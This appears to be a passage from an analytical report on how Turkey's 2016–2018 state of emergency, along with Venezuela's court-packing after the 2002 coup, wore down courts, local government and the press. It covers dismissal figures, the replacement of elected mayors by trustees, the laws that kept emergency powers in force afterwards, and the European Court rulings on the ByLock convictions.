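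The government also used decrees to change ordinary law with no end date, for example on wiretapping, although emergency measures are supposed to lapse with the emergency. The Commission's findings are based on translations of the first ten decrees and do not cover the 22 that followed.

### How many people lost their jobs or their liberty

The main official figures on dismissals come from the appeals board that the government set up in January 2017. The website dusun think took its figures from the board's 2018 report. TRT World, part of the state broadcaster, and the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2020) give a slightly lower total. The UN human rights office gives the highest figure, reported in UN News' *Turkey’s 18-month state of emergency has led to profound human rights violations*.

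| Source | People dismissed | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission | more than 100,000 | All public servants, including soldiers and judges, by December 2016 |
| Appeals board, in dusun think | 129,411 | Everyone dismissed by decree |
| Appeals board, in TRT World and Daily Sabah | 125,678 | The same people, without the 3,733 whom later decrees reinstated |
| Stockholm Center for Freedom | at least 134,000 | Dismissals by decree and some by other routes |
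| UN human rights office, in UN News | 152,000 | Civil servants in the first 18 months |

Aydın's figure of about 130,000 therefore includes the people who got their jobs back, while Ünveren and Solaker (2026), in *How the 2016 coup attempt changed Turkey for good*, leave them out and give about 125,000 for the same purge.

The Stockholm Center for Freedom is sympathetic to the Gülen movement, but its numbers do not look inflated compared with the official ones. It counts 113,290 dismissals by decree, about 12,000 fewer than the state does. It also counts 4,006 dismissed judges and prosecutors, which is plausible because the council supervising judges had already reported 3,673 dismissals by November 2016. Its overall total is higher than the official figure because it includes people who lost their jobs by other routes. That total is still probably too low, because the government has never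 published a full count of the people dismissed directly by ministries and other institutions.

The UN's figure of 152,000 is harder to explain, but it may include people who were later reinstated. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s OHAL Commission reinstates only 2,700 people out of 125,000 appeals* cites the Turkish authorities for more than 110,000 dismissals and 40,000 reinstatements, which add up to close to the UN's figure.

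Detention figures vary partly because Turkish statistics separate police custody from arrest, in which a judge jails a suspect before trial. The same article gives more than 150,000 people taken into custody and 78,000 arrested since the emergency began. The UN's figure of nearly 160,000 arrests in the first 18 months probably refers to custody. Ünveren and Solaker cite an official total of about 390,000 people detained or arrested between 2016 and 2025, about 113,000 of whom were jailed before trial. That total includes more than seven years after the emergency ended, so it overstates the number held under emergency rule.

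The government told the Venice Commission that the police had detained 45,225 suspected Gülenists by 28 October 2016. Of these, 17,711 (39 per cent) had waited more than five days to see a judge, and at least 2,530 had waited more than fifteen. The justice minister had told Muižnieks that custody lasted no more than three or four days in 95 per cent of cases. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Turkey for holding a man for fourteen days without bringing him before a judge, even though a derogation was in force.

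Most of these investigations did not end in a conviction. According to Justice Ministry data in Memleket's July 2026 article *FETÖ ile Mücadelede 10 Yıl*, the authorities had taken legal action against 720,580 people over alleged links to Gülen and reached a final decision on 636,744. Courts convicted 127,102 people, about one in five of those whose cases were decided, and acquitted almost as many. Prosecutors dropped the cases of another 373,642. In the 289 trials directly about the events of 15 July, courts sentenced 4,891 people to prison.

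### The government's defence

The government argued that it was fighting a secret organisation inside the state that ordinary procedures could not reach. According to the Turkish Ministry of Justice, Gülen's followers had spent decades entering the army, the police and the courts, stealing exam questions to win places for their recruits. The ministry said they organised recruits in cells of no more than five people, each under an organiser known as a "brother", and that members knew nothing of the other cells, so exposing one would not expose the rest.

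In the ministry's account, these people had used their positions against the state well before 2016. Gülenist police and prosecutors had fabricated evidence against military officers outside the network in the trials known as Ergenekon and Sledgehammer. Turkey's highest appeal court later confirmed that the evidence was false. In February 2012, Gülenist prosecutors ordered the arrest of the head of the intelligence agency, taking advantage of surgery Erdoğan was due to have. The ministry considered the corruption investigations of December 2013 a coup attempt by judicial means.

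After 2013 the government had also tried milder measures, transferring or investigating many officials it suspected of Gülenist ties and acting against Gülenist businesses. It told the Venice Commission that these measures had little effect because members of the network in other institutions obstructed them. On 6 June 2016, prosecutors in Ankara wrote in an indictment that the network was threatening a military coup, and ten days later a court in Erzincan ruled that it was a terrorist organisation. Within a month, in the government's view, members of the network bombed parliament. If some of the judges and disciplinary board members who would hear the cases also belonged to the network, ordinary procedure could protect the plotters, and a second attempt might succeed.

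The ministry compared the dismissals to lustration, the vetting of officials that Germany and eastern European countries carried out after communism. It argued that public servants owe loyalty to the constitution, that the decrees were limited to terrorist organisations, and that daily life had not changed.

### Suspension instead of dismissal

The Venice Commission agreed that the state could not defeat the conspiracy while some of the conspirators still worked in the army, police and courts, and that it might need a quick procedure with a low standard of proof to remove them. It also accepted that some emergency measures, such as killing infected cattle, have to be irreversible. But it thought that the government could have met the danger from the conspirators with temporary measures.

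Officials could have suspended suspects and decided on dismissal after each person had had a fair hearing. Suspension would have stopped a colonel from ordering tanks into the street just as dismissal did. The government could also have frozen the accounts of suspect organisations and appointed temporary administrators, who could have kept schools and clinics open for their pupils, patients and staff until a court examined each case. The Commission could not see how evicting a civil servant's family helped to prevent a coup.

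The danger of a second coup justified removing people quickly, but not making their removal permanent before they had been heard. By October the government was citing the same danger to extend the emergency. The Commission found this claim "highly speculative", and by then more than 100,000 public servants had already been removed. The comparison with lustration also helps the government less than it seems to, because the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had insisted in 1996 that lustration requires proof of guilt in each case.

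The government's best reply would be that a secret network leaves little evidence, so fair hearings would return some of its members to their posts. The Commission partly allowed for this by requiring only a combination of facts that cast serious and objective doubt on a person's loyalty, rather than proof of a crime, for a dismissal. That standard would still have let some plotters back in, but the government's test, which any contact could satisfy, ended many people's careers on evidence they never saw.

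The Commission supported a proposal for a special body to examine each case, and the government set up its appeals board the following month. Ministers or the president chose most of the seven members, and the board did not start deciding cases until December 2017. It closed in January 2023 after rejecting 109,332 applications and accepting 17,960 (14 per cent), according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. In June 2026 the European Court of Human Rights asked the Turkish government to explain whether the dismissals had been lawful, foreseeable and proportionate.

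## How courts, parliaments and local governments lose their power

After soldiers tried to overthrow Erdoğan, the government moved against the courts, local governments and the press, although the soldiers had not acted for any of them. It believed that Gülen's followers had infiltrated the whole state. Whatever the truth about individual suspects, the remaining judges, councillors and journalists were less able to stop the government. Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, also gained control of his country's highest court after a failed coup, but without declaring an emergency.

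### Judges in Turkey

Turkey began arresting judges four days before it declared a state of emergency. On 16 July 2016, Ankara prosecutors had the police arrest Alparslan Altan, a Constitutional Court judge, on suspicion of belonging to Gülen's network. The prosecutors wrote that the crime of overthrowing the government was "currently being committed across the country" and that suspects might flee, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey*. The police also arrested another member of the court, Erdal Tercan. Turkish law protects senior judges from ordinary arrest unless they are caught committing a crime. The authorities stretched this exception by treating suspected membership of a secret organisation as a crime in progress.

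The Constitutional Court dismissed its two detained members, Altan and Tercan, on 4 August, according to the case note *Firing Bench-mates*. Altan complained to the court about his detention in September 2016, and sixteen months later his former colleagues found it justified, as reported by Turkish Minute, a news site critical of the government. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that Turkey had violated his right to liberty. It also ruled for Tercan in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *ECHR condemns Turkey for arrest of a Constitutional Court judge*. Law and Pluralism's summary of that judgment, *Tercan v. Turkey* (2021), includes a warning that the stretched exception could apply to anyone with immunity, including members of parliament.

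More than 4,500 judges and prosecutors, about a third of the profession, lost their posts in the purge, according to Rechters voor Rechters' *Joint Statement on 10 years of Destruction of Judicial Independence* (2026), which four European judges' groups signed. The government quickly refilled the courts and abolished the minimum mark for the written entrance exam. It also dissolved YARSAV, the largest independent association of judges and prosecutors, by decree, and YARSAV's president went to prison. The signatories claim that political loyalty replaced competence, but this is a judgment about motives, and they were defending their own colleagues. Even so, the lower entry standard and the loss of YARSAV made it easier to appoint loyal judges and harder for the others to object together.

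### Why the Constitutional Court stopped reviewing decrees

The Constitutional Court abandoned its 1991 approach to emergency decrees in October 2016, when it ruled on a challenge by the main opposition party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), to parts of Decrees 668 and 669. The party argued that emergency measures must be temporary, but that these decrees reorganised state institutions and made changes to ordinary laws that would outlast the emergency.

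The Turkish Constitutional Court did not decide whether the decrees really dealt with the emergency. According to its *Press Release Concerning the Decisions on the Decree Laws* (2016), the court held that it could not tell without examining their content, which would amount to the review that the constitution forbids. It gave an example from its own case law. In 1991 it let stand a clause barring lawsuits against the acts of regional governors, because it regarded the clause as part of a genuine emergency decree. In 2003 it annulled a clause with the same content, because the clause was unconstitutional and so could not belong to a genuine emergency decree. By the 2003 reasoning, the court could review any emergency decree it chose.

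The objection to the 2003 ruling is reasonable, but the court could have kept a narrower test. Instead it checked only that the cabinet had issued the decrees during an approved emergency and had sent them to parliament. This let the government decide for itself whether a rule was related to the emergency. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Constitutional Court rejects CHP's appeal to annul decree laws* reports that Levent Gök, who brought the case for the CHP, called the court's decision "a legal scandal".

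The ruling left parliament as the only institution in Turkey that could strike down a decree during the emergency, and Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) had a majority there. Parliament also missed its deadline on Decree 674, which gave the state new powers over local government. The decree was already in force, so the delay did not hurt the government. Parliament kept all its legal powers, but the opposition could neither force an early vote nor win one.

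### Lower courts that refused to obey

The Constitutional Court could still hear complaints from individuals. On 11 January 2018, the same day it approved its former member's detention, it ruled that the authorities had violated the rights of two jailed journalists, Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay. Mehmet Altan had hosted a political discussion programme on a television channel that the government closed under Decree 668. He had been in custody since September 2016.

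The Istanbul courts handling the two cases first said they would wait for the full text of the rulings. Then one of them refused to free the men and called the judgment a "usurpation of authority", according to *Turkey* (2018), a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. A second Istanbul court also rejected Altan's request for release, although the Constitutional Court's decisions bind lower courts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court rejects demand for release of Altan despite Constitutional Court ruling*. The government's spokesman, Bekir Bozdağ, sided with the lower courts, saying the Constitutional Court had "crossed the border drawn by the Constitution" by weighing evidence like a trial court, OBC Transeuropa (2018) reported. But judges can hardly decide whether a detention is lawful without asking what evidence supports it.

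In March the Constitutional Court had to rule for Alpay a second time, and awarded him about $5,100, according to Middle East Eye's *Top Turkish court again rules in favour of jailed journalist*. A constitutional court has no police force, so its rulings take effect only if other judges and officials carry them out. There is no direct evidence of why the Istanbul judges refused, but they knew that thousands of their colleagues had lost their posts, and they had the government's public support. In its 2025 report on Turkey, the European Commission still complained that the authorities had not implemented some of the court's prominent rulings, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom.

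### Decree 674 and the elected mayors

Before the emergency, Turkey's interior minister could already suspend a mayor who was under investigation for an offence connected with the job. The municipal council then elected a replacement, so the party that had won the election could keep the post. Decree 674, issued on 1 September 2016, took this choice away from the council when a mayor lost the post or was detained by police over alleged aid to terrorism. The interior minister instead appointed a replacement, known as a trustee, in large cities and provincial capitals, and the provincial governor did so elsewhere. The trustee only had to be legally eligible for the office. The rule also covered deputy mayors and councillors, and an accusation was enough to trigger it.

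The state used this power mainly in the Kurdish-majority south-east, where the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) had won most of the municipalities affected. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Replacement of Elected Candidates and Mayors* (2020) reports that the state removed 94 mayors under the emergency from 2016 onwards. The emergency had ended by the local elections of March 2019, but after them the interior ministry still replaced the HDP mayors of Diyarbakır, Mardin and Van with the provincial governors. By the following June, the state had removed 32 of the 65 mayors elected for the HDP.

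The purge of public servants also affected the 2019 elections. Six HDP candidates won mayoral races after election officials had accepted their candidacies. The Supreme Election Council then refused to let them take office because the government had dismissed them from public jobs by decree. The council gave the posts to the AKP candidates who had come second. The Venice Commission recommended that Turkey recognise the six winners.

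The Commission accepted that terrorism was a real threat in the region and might justify removing an official who was helping terrorists, but it could not see why the state also had to choose the successor. Suspending a dangerous mayor dealt with the danger, and the council could then elect someone else. If the government feared that the council would choose another supporter of the armed group, it could suspend the individual councillors it suspected. Instead, according to the Commission's information, the trustees did not convene the councils. The Council of Europe's congress of local authorities also worried that the appointed mayors were cutting services and closing women's refuges.

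Ministry officials told the Commission that the suspensions were temporary and that a mayor who was not convicted would return to office. By June 2020, none of the mayors suspended on terrorism charges since October 2016 had returned. A court had acquitted the mayor of Mardin in February 2020 of the charges behind his suspension, but he was still out of office in June. The government replied that it had reinstated five councillors and that other investigations of the mayor were continuing.

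Ahmet Türk won Mardin again in 2024, with Devrim Demir as his co-mayor and 57.4 per cent of the vote. Seven months later the interior ministry removed them and installed the governor, the third time it had put a trustee in charge there. The law requires a review every two months. In February 2026 Devlet Bahçeli, leader of a party allied with Erdoğan, called for Türk's return to office, but the ministry extended the trustee's term in July, according to Cumhuriyet's *Bahçeli 'Makama dönmeli' çağrısı yapmıştı... İçişleri Bakanlığı'ndan Ahmet Türk kararı* (2026). It later extended the term again, to 4 January 2027, according to the activist site Enternasyonal Dayanışma's *Halk iradesine düşmanlık* (2026).

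### The power reaches Istanbul

In October 2024 the police arrested Ahmet Özer, the CHP mayor of Esenyurt, a large Istanbul district, and the government replaced him with a deputy governor as trustee. Within days it also replaced three mayors in the south-east. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2024) said that removing the mayors and dissolving the councils violated the rights of more than half a million voters. In March 2025 a trustee took over Şişli, another Istanbul district. The authorities accused the mayors of both districts of cooperating with a terrorist organisation through an electoral arrangement between the CHP and the pro-Kurdish party.

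By spring 2026, trustees ran thirteen municipalities whose mayors had won in 2024. Ten of the mayors belonged to the DEM Party, the HDP's successor, and three to the CHP, according to *Thirty-one opposition mayors removed from office since 2024 elections* by the Turkish news site Bianet. Bianet also reported that no mayor replaced by a trustee had returned to office in ten years.

Most of the CHP mayors who lost their posts were replaced in a different way. In eighteen other cases the charges were mainly about corruption, not terrorism, so Decree 674 did not apply and the council chose the acting mayor. One of the eighteen was Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, a likely candidate for president. A CHP member took over in fourteen of these municipalities and an AKP member in three. The AKP has gained more municipalities since then. In September 2026 the council of Istanbul's Üsküdar district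 elected an AKP member eight days after the arrest of its CHP mayor, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AKP takes over Üsküdar municipality after mayor's arrest*. In Antalya the council chose a member of the jailed mayor's own party, who then joined the AKP.

By 20 November 2026 the AKP ran 31 of Turkey's 81 provincial and metropolitan municipalities, up from the 24 it had won in the election. *A Strange Case of Local Political Engineering for the Textbooks* (2026), a post on the blog Erkan's Field Diary, reports that none of the seven changes followed a new public vote for mayor. It also cites the European Commission's count of 49 mayors arrested or suspended since the election. Much of this happened through arrests, council votes and defections under ordinary law, but Decree 674 added a way to take a town from the opposition even where the opposition controlled the council.

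### The press and political competition

Decree 668, which the government published twelve days after the coup attempt, closed 131 media organisations. According to Bianet, they were 45 newspapers, 29 publishers and distributors, 23 radio stations, 16 television channels, 15 magazines and three news agencies. In October the Constitutional Court refused to review this decree and one other, so the closures stood without a ruling on whether the emergency had made them necessary.

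The closures left critics with fewer ways to reach the public, and Turkey then held presidential and parliamentary elections under the state of emergency in June 2018. It is hard to establish how many votes the closures changed, because the government was also jailing critics and dismissing civil servants. They may have made later elections less fair, but they did not stop the opposition from winning. The CHP took Istanbul and Ankara in 2019, and in 2024 it came first nationally with 37.81 per cent, while the AKP fell to second place for the first time. For an opposition party that can still win votes, the removal of its mayors after an election is a greater threat.

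### Venezuela, 2002–04

In April 2002, after a general strike and a demonstration that ended in bloodshed, Venezuelan officers detained Chávez and installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, as president. Carmona lasted a day, and Chávez was back in office after 48 hours under arrest. The coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The government's supporters call the events a coup, while the opposition calls them a "popular insurrection" (Cannon 2004).

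Chávez was conciliatory at first. "I do not come with hate or rancor in my heart," he said on television, calling for understanding (PBS, 2002). He announced the resignation of the state oil company's board, which its managers had opposed with a five-week slowdown. The Herald-Standard's *Chavez back in control in Venezuela* called the resignation his strongest conciliatory gesture. But he kept his chief opponent in custody and hinted at "corrective action" against the media that had supported the coup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Chavez Aims for Healing* (2002).

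In August 2002 a slim majority of Venezuela's Supreme Court held that there was not enough evidence to open a criminal investigation into four generals accused of taking part in the coup. The court had replaced two justices sympathetic to Chávez with substitutes for the case, which made the ruling look partisan to his supporters. The day after the ruling, his majority in the National Assembly set up a commission to investigate the justices.

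Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* describes what happened to Franklin Arrieche, the justice who wrote the ruling. Four months after the ruling, the Assembly voted to annul his appointment, saying he had given false information about his qualifications. The constitution required a two-thirds vote to remove a justice, and Arrieche persuaded the court to suspend the Assembly's decision. The court could still protect its members, and he stayed in office for almost two more years.

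After the coup, a national strike from December 2002 to February 2003 severely damaged the economy, and the opposition collected signatures for a referendum to remove Chávez. Judges who ruled against the government began to lose their posts. In October 2003 a disciplinary body dismissed judges of the country's second-highest court, which had ruled that hundreds of Cuban doctors could not practise without local certification. The Supreme Court left the judges' appeals undecided, and the second-highest court effectively closed. In March 2004 a committee of the Supreme Court fired three Caracas judges who had released detained protesters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004). The committee could do this because about 80 per cent of Venezuelan judges had no permanent post, a problem that predated Chávez but had grown under him.

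By 2004 the Supreme Court was thought to be split ten to ten between Chávez's allies and opponents. In March its electoral chamber ruled that disputed signatures for the referendum were valid. The vice-president, José Vicente Rangel, called the justices "perpetrators of a coup". A week later the constitutional chamber, where Chávez's allies had a majority, overruled the electoral chamber.

In May 2004 Venezuela's National Assembly passed a law that raised the number of Supreme Tribunal justices from 20 to 32 and made them easier to appoint and remove. A nominee who failed to get two-thirds of the votes in three rounds could be appointed by a simple majority in the fourth. The Assembly could also annul a justice's appointment by simple majority on vague grounds, such as a "public attitude" that undermined the court's prestige. Because this was called annulment, the Assembly could avoid the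 constitution's two-thirds rule for impeachment, which had given the opposition a veto.

Supporters of the law said the justices had too much work. But justices told Human Rights Watch that only two of the court's six chambers had trouble keeping up, and the law added two justices to all six. Iris Varela, a leading member of the governing coalition, said openly that the "10 coup-backing justices" should be off the court and that the law would remove them.

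The Assembly removed Arrieche in June. This time the court's constitutional chamber rejected his appeal, and a few months later it revoked his ruling on the generals. In July two justices who had ruled for the opposition on the signatures retired to avoid indefinite suspension. In December the Assembly filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies, and these seventeen appointees alone made up a majority of the court. Pedro Carreño, a member of the governing party, promised that the list included "no one who will act against us". A sponsor of the law that created the new seats became one of the new justices and ran the committee that removed 400 lower-court judges. Several jurists challenged the law. The court refused to exclude three justices who owed their seats to it, and after three years it dismissed the cases on procedural grounds.

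### An emergency compared with a memory

Turkey's government used emergency powers, while Venezuela's used an ordinary law, which the memory of the coup helped to justify.

| | Turkey | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Emergency decrees, backed by arrests | A law passed by a slim majority in the Assembly |
| Justification | Gülen's followers had infiltrated the state | Justices had too much work and some had backed the coup |
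| Change to the highest court | Lost two members within three weeks and gave up reviewing decrees within three months | Lost three justices after about two years and gained seventeen by the end of 2004 |
| Other judges | More than 4,500 judges and prosecutors dismissed | 400 lower-court judges removed |
| Media | 131 organisations closed after twelve days | A critical television channel lost its licence after five years |

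The Venezuelan government had to move more slowly than Erdoğan's, partly because it needed the Assembly's votes for each step, while Erdoğan's government could dismiss people first and have parliament approve the decree later. Chávez's opponents had time to organise a strike and a referendum campaign, and the court kept Arrieche in his seat for nearly two years.

A government can invoke the memory of a coup indefinitely. In December 2006 Chávez announced that he would not renew the licence of RCTV, a critical television channel that he accused of serving "coup-plotting". He had also accused its rival Venevisión of involvement in the coup, but that channel had cut its hostile programmes and kept its licence. The Supreme Court put off ruling on RCTV's appeals but quickly allowed a new state channel to use RCTV's transmitters.

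The coup's causal role is less certain in Venezuela than in Turkey. By 2004 Chávez was also trying to survive the referendum, and he might have wanted a friendlier court even without the coup. The best evidence that the coup mattered is that the Assembly's commission began work the day after the ruling on the generals, long before the dispute over signatures.

Chávez did not declare an emergency to take control of the court, so the limits on emergency rule did not apply. His measures had no expiry date, required no derogation notice to other governments and did not have to pass a test of necessity. In 2007 he proposed constitutional changes that would have let him suspend basic rights indefinitely during an emergency without review by the Supreme Court. The court declined to examine the proposal before the referendum, and voters narrowly rejected it.

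## How temporary powers become permanent

Chávez never had to renew the law that gave him control of the Supreme Court, but emergency powers expire unless a government acts to keep them. Turkey's government kept them by repeatedly renewing the emergency, copying emergency rules into ordinary law, changing the constitution while the emergency lasted, and imposing penalties on individuals that remained in force after it ended.

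### Renewing the emergency

Turkey spent two years under emergency rule, until 18 July 2018, although parliament never voted for more than three months of it at once.

Short periods should make a government justify itself often, but they also make each renewal a small decision. Voters could have blamed a legislator who voted to end the emergency for any attack that followed, while nobody could have proved that a particular extension was unnecessary. The government also needed no opposition votes, because the AKP had a majority. It let the emergency end only after the June 2018 elections had brought a new constitution fully into force.

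Officials in Van, a province in eastern Turkey, used the same method after the emergency. In 2019 the governor's office banned nearly all public events 18 times, for 15 days each. It first cited a hunger strike over the isolation of the PKK's jailed leader, Abdullah Öcalan. The strike ended in May, but the office kept issuing bans until late November on the ground that events might lead to violence. Almost seven years after the last ban, the Constitutional Court ruled that the bans had violated the right to hold demonstrations, according to Bianet's *Constitutional Court finds rights violation in Van's recurring protest bans* (2026). The court held that a blanket ban requires a concrete danger that milder measures cannot address.

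### Copying emergency rules into ordinary law

Some emergency rules became permanent through parliament's votes on the decrees. The constitution required these votes as a check on the government, but each decree that parliament approved became an ordinary law with no end date, even though its rules should have ended with the emergency. According to a briefing by OMCT, an international network of groups that campaign against torture, the government used decrees to amend the anti-terror law, the commercial code and the law on universities, where it ended elections for rector. The power to replace elected mayors became permanent in the same way.

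Approval at least let the Constitutional Court review a decree. In June 2021, almost three years after the emergency ended, the court annulled some wording in a law that had approved a dismissal decree, as it explained in its *Decision on the Provisions Regulating the Measure of Dismissal from Public Office* (2022).

The government also wrote a new law to fight terrorism "in ordinary times". A parliamentary committee began work on the bill on 19 July 2018, the day after the emergency ended, and parliament passed it as Law 7145 on 25 July. Human Rights Watch concluded that the government planned to end the emergency "in name only".

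Law 7145 let the authorities keep dismissing public servants, including judges, for alleged contact with terrorist groups. Police could hold terrorism suspects for up to 12 days before charging them, compared with 14 days at the end of the emergency. Provincial governors, whom the president appoints, could bar people from parts of a province for up to 15 days and ban gatherings at particular places or times. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the law also restricted open-air demonstrations to daylight hours.

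Sources differ on how long these powers lasted. Nazli (2021), in *Turkey extends 'undeclared state of emergency'*, gives the law a two-year term, but the powers would then have lapsed a year before parliament extended them. Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press both give three years for dismissals and long custody, which fits the later dates.

In July 2021 the AKP proposed extending the two emergency powers for three more years. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group of judges and lawyers, warned that this would in effect make the emergency permanent, and the opposition objected that the 2023 elections would take place under emergency conditions. The government gave way and parliament extended the two powers by one year, according to Duvar English's *Turkey's parliament approves bill extending emergency powers for another year*. But parliament still added three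 years to the state's power to take over companies by appointing its deposit insurance fund as trustee.

| Power | End date after the 2021 extension | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of public servants for alleged contact with terrorist groups | 31 July 2022 | Lapsed, but the dismissals stand |
| Police custody for up to 12 days | 31 July 2022 | Probably lapsed |
| Company takeovers through the state fund | 31 July 2024 | Unclear whether parliament renewed it |
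| Governors' limits on movement and gatherings | None | In force |

The Stockholm Center for Freedom wrote in July 2026 that the dismissal power had lasted four years in all, which means parliament did not renew it in 2022. The custody power had the same end date. OMCT says the governors' powers also had a three-year term, but Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the bill's provisions in detail, mentioned a time limit only for dismissals and police detention.

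The Constitutional Court took four years to rule on a 2018 challenge to Law 7145. It decided the case on 30 June 2022, a month before the dismissal and custody powers were due to end, and published its *Decision on Law no. 7145 and Law no. 7333* in January 2023. The court upheld both powers. It considered the dismissals proportionate because officials had to give individual reasons and hear the person's defence, which they had not done for people dismissed by list, and it thought seven days was enough time to prepare that defence. It also upheld the governors' powers because people could challenge a ban in the administrative courts, though the Van case shows how long such a challenge can take.

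The same ruling struck down other parts of the package. One had let courts go ninety days without a hearing on whether a suspect should stay in jail before trial. Another had allowed officials to cancel the passports of dismissed people and their spouses.

### Changing the constitution during the emergency

On 16 April 2017, nine months into the emergency, Turkey held a referendum on replacing its parliamentary system with an executive presidency. The amendments abolished the post of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval, issue decrees on executive matters in ordinary times, and declare an emergency without a cabinet decision. Human Rights Watch judged that the changes permanently gave the presidency many powers equivalent to those it held under the emergency.

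The official result was 51.4 per cent in favour, a margin of about 1.38 million votes. On the day of the vote, the Supreme Electoral Council decided to count ballots that lacked the official stamp. OMCT puts their number at 1.5 million. Aydın puts it at about two million and argues that counting them produced the narrow victory.

This is possible only if the disputed ballots were very different from the rest. Excluding two million ballots would have reversed the result only if more than 84 per cent of them were in favour. With 1.5 million, the share would have to be about 96 per cent. The emergency more likely affected the result through the campaign. The government had already closed newspapers and broadcasters and jailed many of its critics, and OMCT argues that a democratic debate was impossible under these conditions. Nearly half the voters still voted no, so the government had not silenced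 the opposition. But about 690,000 people voting the other way would have changed the result, and a freer campaign might have persuaded that many.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe responded by putting Turkey back under formal political monitoring. Two days after the referendum, Turkey's parliament extended the emergency again.

Constitutional change is the hardest of the four routes to reverse. A new majority in parliament could repeal the governors' powers with an ordinary law, but restoring the old constitution would require the votes of at least three-fifths of all members and probably another referendum.

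### Penalties with no end date

The lifetime ban on state employment for people dismissed by decree outlasted the emergency, and ending the power to dismiss does not give them their jobs back. People dismissed under Law 7145 also cannot work for the state again, according to the *Joint Rule 92 submission* (2022) that TLSP, Amnesty International and ICJ sent to the Council of Europe.

Other penalties had similar effects. The authorities cancelled the teaching licences of 22,474 people, which also kept them out of private schools. They seized 784 companies, worth an estimated $14 billion at the time, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom.

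Even people who won their cases did not get everything back. Under Law 7145 and its 2021 successor, reinstated academics could not return to their old universities. The state sent them mainly to universities founded after 2006, outside Ankara, Istanbul and İzmir. Anyone who declined the new post could lose the back pay, and nobody could sue for damages over the dismissal. Reinstated army officers and diplomats went to newly created research centres instead of their former posts. The Constitutional Court annulled all these rules in its 2022 decision, partly because they gave the impression that the reasons for the dismissal still applied.

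### The appeals board

The government set up the appeals board for two years and later extended its term three times. The board reviewed closures of institutions as well as dismissals. Anyone it turned down could appeal to designated administrative courts in Ankara.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that dismissed people had to apply to the board before they could complain to the Court. The ruling had a practical justification, since an international court could hardly examine more than 100,000 dismissals itself. But the board had not yet decided a single case, so the ruling also delayed any outside judgment on the purge for years.

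By the end of 2021 the board had decided 120,703 of the 126,783 applications it had received, accepting 16,060, or 13 per cent. Its final total of 17,960 acceptances implies that it accepted about 29 per cent of the cases it decided in its last year. The board may have left the more doubtful dismissals until last, or become less strict.

The board's seven members made about 127,000 decisions in five years, or roughly a hundred every working day. At that speed they could not have weighed each file themselves, even with a large staff. OMCT says many of the board's rejections relied on secret witness statements and intelligence information, which applicants would have found hard to answer. In 2022, OMCT warned that the backlog in the later stages of appeal could take well over a decade to clear.

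### *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*

Many criminal convictions also depended on associations that had been legal at the time. Police arrested Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, in 2016. Euronews (2023) reported that prosecutors cited his alleged use of the messaging app ByLock, suspicious banking activity, his membership of a trade union and an association, and an anonymous informant. In 2017 a court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison for belonging to a terrorist organisation. Turkish courts rejected all his appeals.

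In September 2023 the European Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled in his favour. To convict someone of this offence, a court must establish that he knowingly and willingly belonged to the organisation. The Turkish courts had treated the use of ByLock as enough to prove this, which created an almost automatic presumption of guilt. They had also violated his right to a fair trial and his freedom of association. The Grand Chamber found that the problem was systemic and affected thousands of similar convictions, so Turkey had to reconsider his case and also change how its courts treated the evidence.

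A year later, a court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court again convicts teacher of terrorism* (2024).

In June 2025 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in which member governments oversee how states carry out the European Court's judgments, responded fairly mildly. It welcomed some rulings in which Turkey's highest appeal court had examined intent properly, and invited the government to find a way to keep the European Court from having to find the same violation repeatedly.

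The European Court has continued to do so. In July 2025 it decided 239 applications together in Demirhan and Others (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Türkiye*), and in December it decided another 2,420. Three more judgments in September 2026 covered 947 applicants, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026). The Court has treated a retrial as the main remedy. In one group of 893 cases it awarded no compensation for the applicants' suffering, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*.

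On 5 May 2026 the Grand Chamber extended its reasoning beyond ByLock in *Yasak v. Türkiye*. Turkish courts had sentenced Şaban Yasak to seven and a half years, partly for lawful activities in the Gülen movement's schools and other educational work, without showing how these activities proved that he knew of any terrorist aim. The Grand Chamber found a violation by 11 votes to six, reversing a smaller panel's 2024 ruling, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) by the ECBA, an association of European defence lawyers that took part in the case.

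Six weeks later, Turkey's Constitutional Court unanimously upheld Derya Baş's ByLock conviction. Messages that the authorities attributed to her showed her attending Gülenist gatherings, collecting donations and arranging newspaper subscriptions, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top court rejects rights violation claim in ByLock conviction*. The court therefore had evidence of what she had done, beyond the app being on her phone. But collecting donations and arranging subscriptions are ordinary activities that do not show she knew of a terrorist purpose.

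The latest Turkish government figures, reported in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026), cover the 2,659 people who won in Strasbourg in 2025. By October 2026, 1,598 of them had asked for a retrial and courts had granted 1,499 of the requests. Only 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal, and all the others were still before trial or appeal courts. No reopened case had ended in a final conviction either, so the figures are not evidence that judges are refusing to acquit, but people who win in Strasbourg then face another long wait. In early December 2026 the Committee of Ministers again called on Turkey to correct the flaws in these convictions.

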